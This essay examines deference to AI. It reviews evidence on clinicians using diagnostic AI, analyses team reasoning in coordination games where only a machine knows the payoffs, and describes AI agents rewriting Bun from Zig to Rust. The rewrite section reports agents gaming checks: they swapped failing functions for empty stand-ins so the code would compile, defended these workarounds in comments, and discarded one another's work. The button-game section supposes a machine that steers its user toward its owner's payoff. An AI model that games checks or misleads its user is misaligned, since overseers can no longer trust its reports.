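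Jäger and Dormandy object that preemption detaches a person from her own grounds for a belief. When a senior colleague overrules the radiologist, she can usually work out what he saw, which gives her new grounds to replace her old ones. If a program overrules her and returns only a mark, she gets no new grounds.

Lange would have the clinician defer to the system by default, but withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the domain in which the system was validated, as when a program tested on adults reads a child's scan. The same applies if there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

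He presents this as a total-evidence view, but a defender of preemption could accept most of it. The first three situations concern the system's credibility, and Lange notes that Constantin and Grundmann, who defend preemption, already allow evidence against a source to defeat its authority. Only the fourth situation gives weight to reasons about the patient. It resembles the scans on which the radiologist is 97% reliable, but Lange requires only that the clinician's reasons be ones the system plausibly missed. Almost anything in the patient's file could qualify, and if she treated every such reason as grounds for overriding the system, she would lose much of its accuracy. Lange doesn't ask her to go that far. The clinician could give the system the new information and ask for another assessment, or weigh the information against the system's conclusion herself.

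### Can a program be an authority?

Both views assume that the system can be an authority. Rico Hauswald has argued that it can, in a functional sense. As *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument, people's relations with AI systems resemble their relations with human authorities in how unequal the knowledge is, how opaque the reasoning is, and how people defer. Lange agrees. Some philosophers require an authority to have beliefs and to be able to communicate its reasons, but Lange rejects this requirement because he finds it so plausible that AI systems already serve as authorities.

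*Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by Ferrario and co-authors, argues that AI systems cannot be genuine experts, however accurate their predictions, because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. But a person who successfully makes a system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it, and the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. Any obligation to rely on superior knowledge would then be an obligation to rely on the radiologist working with the program, not on the program alone.

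Part of this dispute is over how to use the word "authority", and the track-record argument depends only on reliability. In practice, though, the hybrid proposal implies that the emergency doctor should rely on the pair. That is good advice if the pair is at least as accurate as the program, which depends on how well people combine a system's answers with their own.

### How well people combine the two

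Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Where the human was better, the combination did better than the human alone by 0.46.

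One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but people with the AI reached only 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI again 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If they are right, the radiologist is least able to recognise her 97% scans when the system outperforms her. Most of these experiments had a person make the final choice after seeing the AI's answer, and all of them predate the current generation of AI systems.

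Agarwal and colleagues tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities under four conditions, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The study measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, and the best possible combination of its predictions and theirs would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

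The AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to its own, but their average accuracy did not improve. The predictions improved their estimates when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence although it came from the same X-ray they had read. According to their model, underweighting the AI would not by itself have left the radiologists worse off than working without it. Treating the prediction as independent makes them count some of the evidence twice, which can make a helpful prediction harmful.

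They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 389 radiologists in ordinary practice as they read 117,063 scans for lung clots at an American health system that was introducing an AI tool. The radiologists accepted 97% of the tool's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. When most patients have no clot, a radiologist in doubt has better grounds for rejecting a positive result than a negative one, so the gap need not reflect prejudice against the tool.

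The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive marks in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped challenging it; the data don't show which. Patient mortality stayed about the same, which is mildly reassuring, but not every missed or falsely diagnosed clot would show up in mortality figures.

The study also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the tool's alerts. One group did so for 26% of alerts and accepted 91% of positive marks. Two other groups each accepted 81%, so a hospital that counted only overrides would see no difference between them, but one hovered over 8% of alerts and the other over 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suspect that the 8% group was bypassing the tool and the 45% group was vetting it.

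Some combinations of clinician and AI clearly work. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial that assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammography screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial didn't test the AI alone, so we don't know whether it would have done as well without radiologists. Sánchez suggests that such systems help because they point to a specific spot, which a clinician can check quickly. Checking a whole diagnosis may take nearly as much reasoning as making one.

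### Wrong advice and persuasive reasons

The radiologist could follow a good system on every scan and still be right 95% of the time. She is worse off if the system is less accurate than she thinks, because people seem to follow bad advice readily. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and the least experienced readers' from 80% to 20%. A real product with that error rate would not stay in use for long, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary screening. But they show that even very experienced readers can miss what they would otherwise have noticed.

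A system can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers found 71% of a set of cancers without help, but only 39% of the same cancers when AI prompts failed to mark them. Advice that seems to come from a person can mislead clinicians too. When researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert, it did about equal damage.

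There is less evidence on language models, which can produce a whole diagnosis and an argument for it. In the randomised trial that Sánchez considers the most rigorous, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with their usual resources, and half of them also used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation. GPT-4 is now an old model, and stronger ones would presumably score higher alone, but that would not by itself help physicians recognise when to follow them.

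Another trial enrolled 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received suggestions without deliberate errors. Because all the physicians had been trained, the trial can't show whether training helped, only that it was not enough to prevent this drop in accuracy.

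Many language models generate a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps in words, before giving an answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this text misleads people because it resembles a person thinking through a problem but does not necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer. On this account, the resemblance makes the system look like something one could defer to, and people then defer if they also believe that it knows more than they do.

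Lack and colleagues want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no new experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The recommendation also seems too broad for a clinician. If the displayed reasoning mentions a narrowed artery in the left lung, the radiologist can look at that artery. But she can't conclude that the artery was the reason for the diagnosis, or that a fluent argument makes the diagnosis more likely to be right.

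Putting her own reasons to the system, as Lange suggests, carries a different risk, which is that the system may change its answer merely because the radiologist objected. Its agreement would then only repeat her opinion, and she should not count it as a second one. Alnasser and colleagues recorded 32,340 replies from 14 language models to simulated users who rejected an answer with remarks like "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies and dropped it in 15%, with the share dropped ranging from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. When challenged on health advice, the models most often passed authority to someone else, in many cases by recommending a doctor, which would be little help to a radiologist.

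The clinician remains responsible for her report whether or not she follows the system's advice. According to Sánchez, a clinician may be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, and for disregarding available information if she rejects a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has reportedly received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

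### Keeping the ability to disagree

Lange thinks his account would help clinicians keep their skills, because it requires them to stay alert for reasons not to defer. It is uncertain whether they otherwise lose those skills. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after.

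A fall of six percentage points matters to patients, but the examinations were not randomly assigned to the two periods. The patients may have differed, or something else may have changed at the centres over those months.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI and in 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Their final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

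Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations during the second period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, a doctor whose system breaks down permanently would recover, but one who works with it every day might still be less able to notice what it has missed. The study by Pedersen and colleagues was also small enough to have missed a modest effect. Three of the six experienced doctors found fewer polyps afterwards, and the other three found more.

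The radiologist's skill is worth keeping only if it sometimes improves a report, and for that she needs to know where she reads scans better than the system does. She can't find this out if she always sees the system's mark before she looks at the scan, because her reading is then no longer independent. If she recorded her own diagnosis first on some scans, and somebody later checked the disagreements against what happened to the patients, she would get some practice and, eventually, a record of the kinds of disagreement in which she tends to be right.

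## A coordination game in which only the machine knows the payoffs

The radiologist and the diagnostic program answered the same question, and either could have answered it alone. In other tasks neither party achieves anything alone, because the result depends on what both do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, has a simple model of such a task, called Hi-Lo. Two players who cannot communicate each choose High or Low. If both choose High, each gets 10, and if both choose Low, each gets 1. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

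Hardly anyone finds this difficult. Gold's *Team Reasoning* cites an experiment in which 54 of 56 people chose High. But standard game theory cannot explain why High is the rational choice. Some economists and philosophers explain it by team reasoning, in which each player asks "what should we do?", finds the best combination of actions for the group, and does her part in it. They have spelled out exactly what this reasoning requires, so we can ask whether a person could still do it with a machine that knows things she doesn't.

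### Why best replies leave the choice open

In standard game theory, each player looks for the best reply to what she expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that the other player chooses High. Then High gives her 10*p* on average and Low gives her 1 − *p*, so High is better if *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

That is a low threshold, but she still needs a reason to think the other player is that likely to choose High. He will choose High only if he thinks the probability that *she* will is more than 1/11, and that depends on what he thinks she expects of him. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) explains that this circularity remains even if both players are perfectly rational and know this about each other. If each expects the other to choose Low, each does best by choosing Low, and neither has reasoned badly.

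*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) examines several attempts to break the circle. In one, a player who has no idea what the other will do treats High and Low as equally likely. High is then worth 5 on average and Low only 0.5. But the other player can reason the same way and would then choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption of even odds. In another attempt, cognitive hierarchy theory, some players expect the others to choose at random, slightly deeper thinkers expect to meet players of that kind, and so on. All of them choose High. This may describe how people think, but the players reach the right answer through beliefs about one another that are often false.

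Caring about each other wouldn't help the players either, because they always receive equal amounts. A player who gives some weight to her partner's payoff faces the same numbers as before, so two altruists can get stuck in Hi-Lo just as two egoists can.

### The reasoning, premise by premise

Gold and Sugden set out team reasoning as an argument with four premises. A player of Hi-Lo would reason as follows:

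1. I am a member of a group, which consists of the two of us.
2. It is common knowledge between us that each of us identifies with the group.
3. It is common knowledge between us that each of us wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge between us that one combination of actions, both choosing High, gives the group a higher payoff than any other.

Therefore I should do my part in that combination, which is to choose High.

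Identifying with a group, in this sense, means thinking of it as a single agent pursuing a single objective. Something is common knowledge in a group if it is true, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fourth premise requires a single best combination, so the argument does not determine which to choose if two are tied for best.

Team reasoning reaches an unconditional conclusion because it compares the four combinations of actions open to the pair, one of which is best. Best-reply reasoning compares only a player's own two actions, and which one is better depends on what her partner does. A player who chooses High through team reasoning isn't taking a blind risk, because whenever the premises are true, her partner should also choose High by the same argument.

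### Bacharach and Sugden

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, who developed the fullest theories of team reasoning, disagree about what a player should do when she can't be sure that her partner thinks of the two of them as a group. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, compares their answers using the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. If the group's payoff is the average of the players' payoffs, it is 8 when both cooperate, 6 when both defect, and 5 when only one cooperates.

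Bacharach's player looks for the rule that would be best for the pair if each player followed it when thinking as "we" and defected otherwise. With these payoffs, the best rule is to cooperate if the chance that any given player thinks this way is above one half. If the chance is 60%, she cooperates and accepts a 40% risk of ending up with nothing.

Sugden's player will not act on team reasoning until she has reason to believe that her partner identifies with the group and will also act on team reasoning. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have ratified it. A country can commit itself by ratifying early, but it doesn't have to do anything until enough others join.

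Bacharach and Sugden also differ on what the group may aim at. Bacharach expected a group to prefer any outcome that is better for some members and worse for none. Beyond that he left its goal open and allowed that members might sacrifice themselves for it. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Gold and Colman discuss, the pair gets 5 in total if one player cooperates and 2 if neither does. A player who wants the highest total will therefore cooperate even if certain that her partner will defect. Sugden rules this out because he thinks team reasoning should benefit everyone who takes part. In his later work, he counts an arrangement as a possible solution if it gives every player more than she could guarantee herself alone. Gold and Colman point out that both players choosing Low in Hi-Lo then qualifies, so this version of the theory no longer explains why people choose High.

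Bacharach thought that joining a team depends on how a player sees the problem, not on a decision. She either sees it as "ours" or doesn't, much as people see a certain drawing as a duck or a rabbit, and obvious common interests make her more likely to see it as "ours". Sugden thought that people choose to join a team, and that public commitments or long experience of others doing their part can give them the assurance they need to do so.

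### Objections to the theory

The game theorist Ken Binmore says that anyone who thinks it rational to cooperate in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma has given "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". The payoffs are supposed to include everything a player wants to achieve, so if she cooperates, she must have wanted something that the payoffs left out. Gold replies that the payoffs cover only what a player wants as an individual, and that she may want something else as a member of a group. Petersson (2017), in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, partly agrees with Binmore, accepting that two players who act as one agent are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But that is hardly a failing in a theory about how people avoid such dilemmas. The objection is also much weaker against Hi-Lo, where the players already want the same thing and still have no reason to choose High.

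Roth argues in *Team Reasoning and Shared Intention* that a team reasoner needs some belief or presumption about the other participants. This threatens to make the theory redundant, because a player with good evidence that her partner will choose High can choose High as a best reply. The best answer is probably that she can know how her partner sees the problem without yet knowing what he will do. If she knows only that he wants what is best for both of them, she is in the same position as the two altruists. If she also knows that he is asking what the two of them should do, team reasoning gives her an answer, while best-reply reasoning still doesn't.

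Another difficulty is that rationality may not require anyone to identify with a group. The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that a theory of rational choice should settle whether people ought to act as individuals or as a group. Gold and Colman doubt that it can, at least if rationality means choosing good means to given goals. Whether identifying with the group serves someone's goals depends on whether the goals that count are the individual's or the group's, and that would have to be settled first. They think an argument that people *ought* to identify with a group would have to draw on morality. This seems right, and it means that the four premises can guide people who already identify with the group but don't give others a reason to do so.

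It is also hard to show that people reason this way. Almost everyone chooses High, so an ordinary game of Hi-Lo can't distinguish team reasoning from rival theories. Researchers have made coordination harder, for instance by adding options or giving the two players unequal payoffs. Gold describes four such experiments that compared team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory and finds their results mixed.

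### Robots that reason as a team

The philosopher Raul Hakli thinks this puzzle could become a practical problem in robotics. In *Team Reasoning and Group Agency* (2016), Hakli warns that robots built on standard game theory alone will not coordinate with people in ways people find natural. Suppose a robot and a person have to carry a table out of a room that has a wide door and a narrow one, and they can't communicate. A robot that looks for its best reply has to predict which door the person will choose, while she is trying to predict the robot's choice.

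Hakli's alternative starts from the pair's options. In the table example, the robot would list the four combinations of doors and discard the two in which they head for different doors, since neither gets the table out. It would then rank the wide door above the other and work out its own part from that. The robot only needs to be able to represent the pair as having an intention and options of its own, and nobody has to build a third agent to represent the team. Hakli returned to planning by humans and robots in *Cooperative Human–Robot Planning with Team Reasoning* (2017).

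Some philosophers think a robot needs less than this. Kirk Ludwig argues that individual intentions are enough. If you and I each intend to get the highest payoff for the group, and we can get it only by both choosing High, each of us can infer what to do. Hakli replies that this works only because "highest" is part of the intention, which makes choosing High a necessary means to it. Suppose two people carrying a table intend to get it out of a room, and they could use either of two doors. Both prefer the wide door, but each can choose only their own direction, so neither can work out from that preference where to go unless they think of the choice as one the pair makes. Petersson likewise doubts that Michael Bratman's theory of shared intention, discussed in the next section, would let players solve Hi-Lo.

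Even a robot that reasons this way can choose the wrong door if it ranks the options differently from its partner. If someone has left a trolley in the wide doorway and the robot hasn't detected it, the robot will head for the wide door and the person for the narrow one. Hakli avoids the problem by assuming that both parties know what each option is worth and that this is common knowledge.

The person also has to be willing to treat the robot as a partner. *Algorithm exploitation* (Jurgis Karpus and co-authors, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or an AI system. Participants cooperated less with the AI and exploited it more, even though they expected it to be as cooperative as a human, so low expectations can't explain the difference. They may have trusted the machine to do its part without thinking of the two of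 them as "we", perhaps because cheating a machine seemed to harm nobody. People might treat a machine more like a partner in Hi-Lo, where there is nothing to gain by cheating. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, and people who now work with AI systems every day may behave differently.

### Two buttons

Rosa and a machine each have two buttons, A and B. If they press the same letter, each side gets 10 for one letter and 1 for the other. If they press different letters, neither side gets anything. The machine's share goes to the company that runs it. Rosa knows all this, but only the machine knows which letter is worth 10. The machine's screen shows "A", Rosa presses A, the machine does the same, and each side gets 10.

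Without the message, team reasoning would not have helped her choose, because each matching pair had an expected value of 5.5 as far as she could tell. Once she had the message, did she reason as a member of a team, or did she just follow instructions?

The case for team reasoning is that the message supplied the fourth premise. This premise is that one combination is best for the group and that this is common knowledge, but people can come to know it in any way. Gold and Sugden illustrate group reasoning with an open meeting at which someone announces each premise and everyone acknowledges it as true. People at such a meeting may well accept some premises on the word of whoever is best informed, as the physicists in the charm experiment did. On this view, Rosa accepted the machine's testimony that they would do best if both pressed A, and worked out for herself which button to press.

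The case against is that Rosa never looked for the best combination of actions. Bacharach (1999) describes a team reasoner as someone who "computes, and chooses her component in" such a combination. Here the machine did the computing and Rosa received the result. She would have pressed B just as readily if the screen had shown "B", and nothing she knew could have changed which button it showed. A crane driver who follows hand signals from someone on the ground does much the same, and it seems natural to say that the signaller is directing him.

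Her choice can't settle the matter, because pressing A was also her best reply. If she expected the machine to press the button it had displayed, A would pay her at least 1 and B nothing. She didn't have to believe that A was the better pair, or care whether the company got anything. She did have good reason to expect the machine to press A. Gold and Colman discuss an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann that a player learns nothing from a message about what the other will do if the sender would want the same response whatever he intended to do. That problem doesn't arise in Rosa's game, because the machine's side gains from her pressing A only if the machine presses A too.

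The content of the message makes more difference. "A" could mean "press A", which gives Rosa a conclusion, or "both pressing A pays 10", which gives her a premise. Suppose her A button is broken and the machine hasn't detected this. With only an instruction, she can only report that she can't follow it, but if she knows the payoff for both pressing A, she can work out that both pressing B is now their best option and propose it. She still depends on the machine for the payoffs, but she uses them to reason about what the two of them should do.

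Bacharach's word "computes" fits the usual case, in which every player can see the payoffs. Accepting a premise from the machine still seems compatible with team reasoning, as long as Rosa accepts it as a claim about what is best for the pair and would still use it that way if circumstances changed. But if she would press whatever the screen shows, for whatever reason, the machine is directing her, even though she presses the same button and gets the same 10.

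### A third pair

In the game with two buttons, Rosa could at least be sure that the machine's side had no reason to mislead her. This game adds a button C. If both press C, the company gets 15 and Rosa gets 4. Each side still gets 10 if both press A, and 1 if both press B. Rosa knows these are the possible payoffs, but not which button goes with which. The machine's screen shows "C".

Before she presses, she can't tell whether C is the best pair, because the message "C" would look the same if C paid 10 to each. After they both press it, she gets 4 and, because she knew that 10 was possible, she can tell that the machine has steered her away from the best pair. Without that knowledge, she might have been pleased with 4.

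Disobeying the machine wouldn't tell her much either. If she presses A while the machine presses C, she gets nothing, whatever a pair of As is worth. She can learn what a pair pays only if the machine presses the same button. Even if she is sure that it is favouring the company, pressing C is still her best reply, because it gets her 4 instead of nothing.

She would be in a stronger position if she could press first and let the machine see her choice, because the machine's side also gets nothing from a mismatch and would do best to match her. Pressing a random button would then give her 5 on average, compared with 4 from following a machine that always steers her to the company's favourite. Following a machine that always displays the best pair for both of them would give her 10. If she doesn't know which kind of machine she has, following is better as long as the probability *q* that it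 is the second kind is above 1/6, since 10*q* + 4(1 − *q*) is then more than 5. Even a rather suspicious player should therefore usually do what the screen shows, so when people follow a machine's advice, that is weak evidence that they think it is on their side.

She could learn more over many rounds, with the payoffs reshuffled among the buttons each time. If the machine favoured the company in one round out of five, her average would fall from 10 to 8.8. She would notice the first payment of 4 if she saw each payment separately, but she might never notice if she saw only a monthly total that also varied for other reasons. A perfect record in rounds with small payoffs would be weak evidence of how the machine would act in a round where the company had far more to gain.

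The problem is the third premise, that each member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible. In ordinary Hi-Lo, the players have some reason to believe this of each other, because they can see from the payoffs that their interests coincide. Rosa can't see which payoffs go with which buttons, so she has to rely on the machine to identify the best pair while also wondering whether it is looking for the best pair for both of them. The machine's message can't settle this, because a machine that favoured the company could display the same message. She needs evidence from elsewhere, such as payment records or an inspection by someone with no stake in the company. The section on alignment research takes up whether anyone can verify an AI system's goals in this way.

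Rosa also doesn't need to settle whether the machine "wants" anything. Gold notes that economists usually attribute reasoning to people because they behave consistently, whatever goes on in their heads. By that standard, the machine pursues the team's goal if it reliably displays and presses the button that is best for the pair, even when another would pay the company more. If it doesn't, Rosa's complaint is against the company, which set the machine's aims and collected the 15.

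She and the company would also have to agree on the team's goal. If the company got 18 instead of 15 when both pressed C, the total would be 22, against 20 for A. A machine designed to maximise the total would then display "C" without deceiving anyone, since C would be best for the pair by that measure, and Rosa would still get 4. Bacharach's theory allows such a goal. Even under Sugden's later version, the outcome might be acceptable, because 4 is more than she could guarantee herself alone. Rosa may well think that a fair partner would have chosen A, but if nobody asked her how to weigh her share against the company's, someone else decided that before the game began.

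## A software rewrite by AI agents under one engineer

Rosa's game ended when she pressed a button. Most joint work takes longer, and the people doing it have to plan, notice when something goes wrong and adjust to one another. In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner spent eleven days on a project of this kind, supervising AI agents (systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own) as they rewrote Bun. Bun is a program he created for running JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month.

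Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves when the program no longer needs it. Bun's programmers sometimes released memory too early, twice or not at all, which made Bun leak memory or crash. Rust, another language, releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that could make these mistakes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate the 535,496 lines of Zig, and says they would never have done it.

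Sumner's report calls for some caution because a success would advertise his employer's product. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, and he used an unreleased version of its model Claude for much of the rewrite. But Bun's code is public, so critics can check some of his claims.

### What he specified

Sumner wanted to move Bun from Zig to Rust while keeping its architecture and changing its behaviour as little as possible. He decided that the Rust code should read like a direct translation of the Zig, even where a Rust programmer would have written it differently, so that his team could still maintain it. Before the agents wrote any code, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns that recur in Bun, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the agents. According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, it was 600 lines long. Its rules were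 specific. One banned Rust's usual way of writing code that has to wait for something, because Bun already had its own way of doing this. Agents then went through the program's data structures and proposed how long each piece of memory should last. Other agents checked the proposals, and Sumner read the results himself.

After a trial on three files, he set the agents to work on all 1,448. He ran about fifty workflows. In a typical one, an agent did a task, two others looked for faults in the result, and another made the corrections. At the busiest times, 64 agents worked at once and produced about 1,300 lines of code a minute.

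Sumner's instructions were not always good enough, but in two cases he responded by changing them and left the code to the agents. Two minutes into the main run, the agents began to undo one another's work. One agent set aside changes that others had not yet recorded, another restored them, and a further command discarded them. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, the agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and began to write long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

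### What the tests covered and what he read

Bun's team had written its tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on the old and the new version. On Linux there are about 60,000 tests, with nearly 1.4 million separate checks. At first 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. On 14 May every test passed on all six platforms Bun supports. Sumner made sure the tests were really running, tried some commands himself, and merged the new code into Bun's main codebase. He writes that he was confident enough by then to commit to the rewrite, but not to release it.

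The change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them nonstop at one line a second would have taken nearly twelve days, longer than the project lasted. Sumner compared much of the Rust code with the Zig code himself. For the rest, he checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two versions and enforcing the guide.

The engineer's dependence on the agents was mostly translucent, like that of the physicists who used another group's measurements. He had written the first version of Bun and could have checked almost any single file, but not all of them. Spot checks gave him some evidence about the lines he hadn't read, but little about faults that occur only once in a hundred thousand lines.

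The reviewing agents covered every line. Each saw only the proposed change, without the author's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection later, but Rust released the connection's memory at once. The library would have kept using that memory and then released it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing agent found the fault. However, the author and reviewer were copies of the same model and may have shared blind spots.

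*Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026) reports that no human formally approved the change before it was merged. A GitHub user produced this analysis with AI agents and has already had to correct it once. If this account is right, the only person who vouched for the code was the one who had commissioned it.

### What turned up afterwards

By July Sumner knew of 19 regressions (faults that the old version did not have), and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. For example, programmers often insert a line that stops the program if some condition is false. Zig always evaluates the condition, but with the Rust form that the agents used, the compiler removes the whole line from the version that users get. One such line, which looked almost identical in the two languages, contained a step that the program needed, so the program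 worked for developers and failed for some users.

Another regression would have been easy to spot. An agent had set a size to 64 as a placeholder, where the Zig code used a larger number, and had said so in a comment. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. Evidently no test used that many files, and nobody who understood the comment acted on it in time.

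Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects to the whole method of checking. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests could catch everything. He is not a neutral critic, since he had fallen out with Sumner, and he calls the million lines "unreviewed", which ignores both the reviewing agents and what Sumner read. The tests also had less to catch than he suggests, because they had to show that the new version behaved like the old one, while Rust's compiler looked for memory faults that the tests had missed. But the filename limit supports his main point, that passing the tests is little evidence about behaviour nobody thought to test.

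The compiler has limits too. About 4% of the Rust code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler relies on the programmer to make sure the code handles memory correctly. A bug report summarised in Random Chaos' *Bun Rust rewrite* showed that an unsafe block could pass freed memory to code outside it, which defeats the purpose of the marking. Miri, the tool that exposed this, checks a program as it runs and reports forbidden uses of memory. According to Rust's documentation, Miri can find such faults only in the runs it checks and can never show that there are none. In the week of the merge, the team also patched 36 security problems that an attacker might have reached, according to the changelog summary *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026). Some of those may have come from the Zig code, since the agents copied it closely.

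Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* also reports a dispute over whether someone altered tests so that the Rust version would pass, as critics say. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Both could be true. One test passed only if Bun failed to read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and the Rust version could read the file because it uses less memory for each level. Changing a test like that does no harm, but users have to trust whoever decides which changes are harmless.

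The evidence from use is fairly good. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, found that the new version no longer had a serious memory leak. Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, has run on it since June. Willison confirmed this in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* (2026) by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy. Sumner's team announced the stable version on 20 August in *Bun 1.4* (2026). Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed another 202 issues, but we can't tell from that number alone how many faults the rewrite introduced.

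### Plans that fit together

A good result doesn't show that Sumner and the agents produced it jointly. Michael Bratman's theory, which he set out in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992) and developed in *Shared Agency* (2014), is the usual starting point for deciding this. He asks what two people need if they are to paint a house together, and not merely paint the same house at the same time. His conditions are roughly these:

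1. Each intends that the two of them paint the house, and that they do so partly because the other intends it too.
2. Each intends that their sub-plans mesh, which means that it is possible to carry out all of them.
3. Each responds to what the other intends and does, and adjusts their own part accordingly.
4. Each is prepared to help the other if the other needs it.
5. All of this is common knowledge between them.

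The second half of the first condition excludes a gangster who intends that you and he go to New York together and plans to get you there by locking you in the boot of his car. The fourth condition excludes two singers who each perform their half of a duet well but wouldn't help if the other lost her place. Bratman thinks they sing together intentionally but don't fully cooperate.

Two people's sub-plans can mesh even if neither knows the other's. If one painter wants the whole house red and the other wants it all blue, their plans conflict. But if one buys the paint, the other needn't know which shop it came from. Sumner's ignorance of how an agent translated a particular function therefore doesn't rule out shared activity, just as the beam specialist's ignorance of detectors didn't.

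The agents used empty stand-ins to get the code to compile, which did not mesh with Sumner's aim. He wanted the code to compile because he wanted Bun to work, but the stand-ins removed what the code did. He noticed this because he was reading the agents' output, but he missed the filename limit, a smaller failure of the same kind.

Responsiveness is easier to find. The agents revised their work when a compiler or a reviewer reported an error, and Sumner rewrote their instructions when he saw a pattern in their mistakes. There was also something like mutual support. Before the project began, Sumner had tried to remove circular dependencies from Bun but hadn't removed enough of them, so agents worked out where the affected code should go and moved it. But they did this because he told them to, and Bratman means help given more readily. Stronger evidence would be an agent telling Sumner, unasked,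 that his plan was wrong, but he describes no such case.

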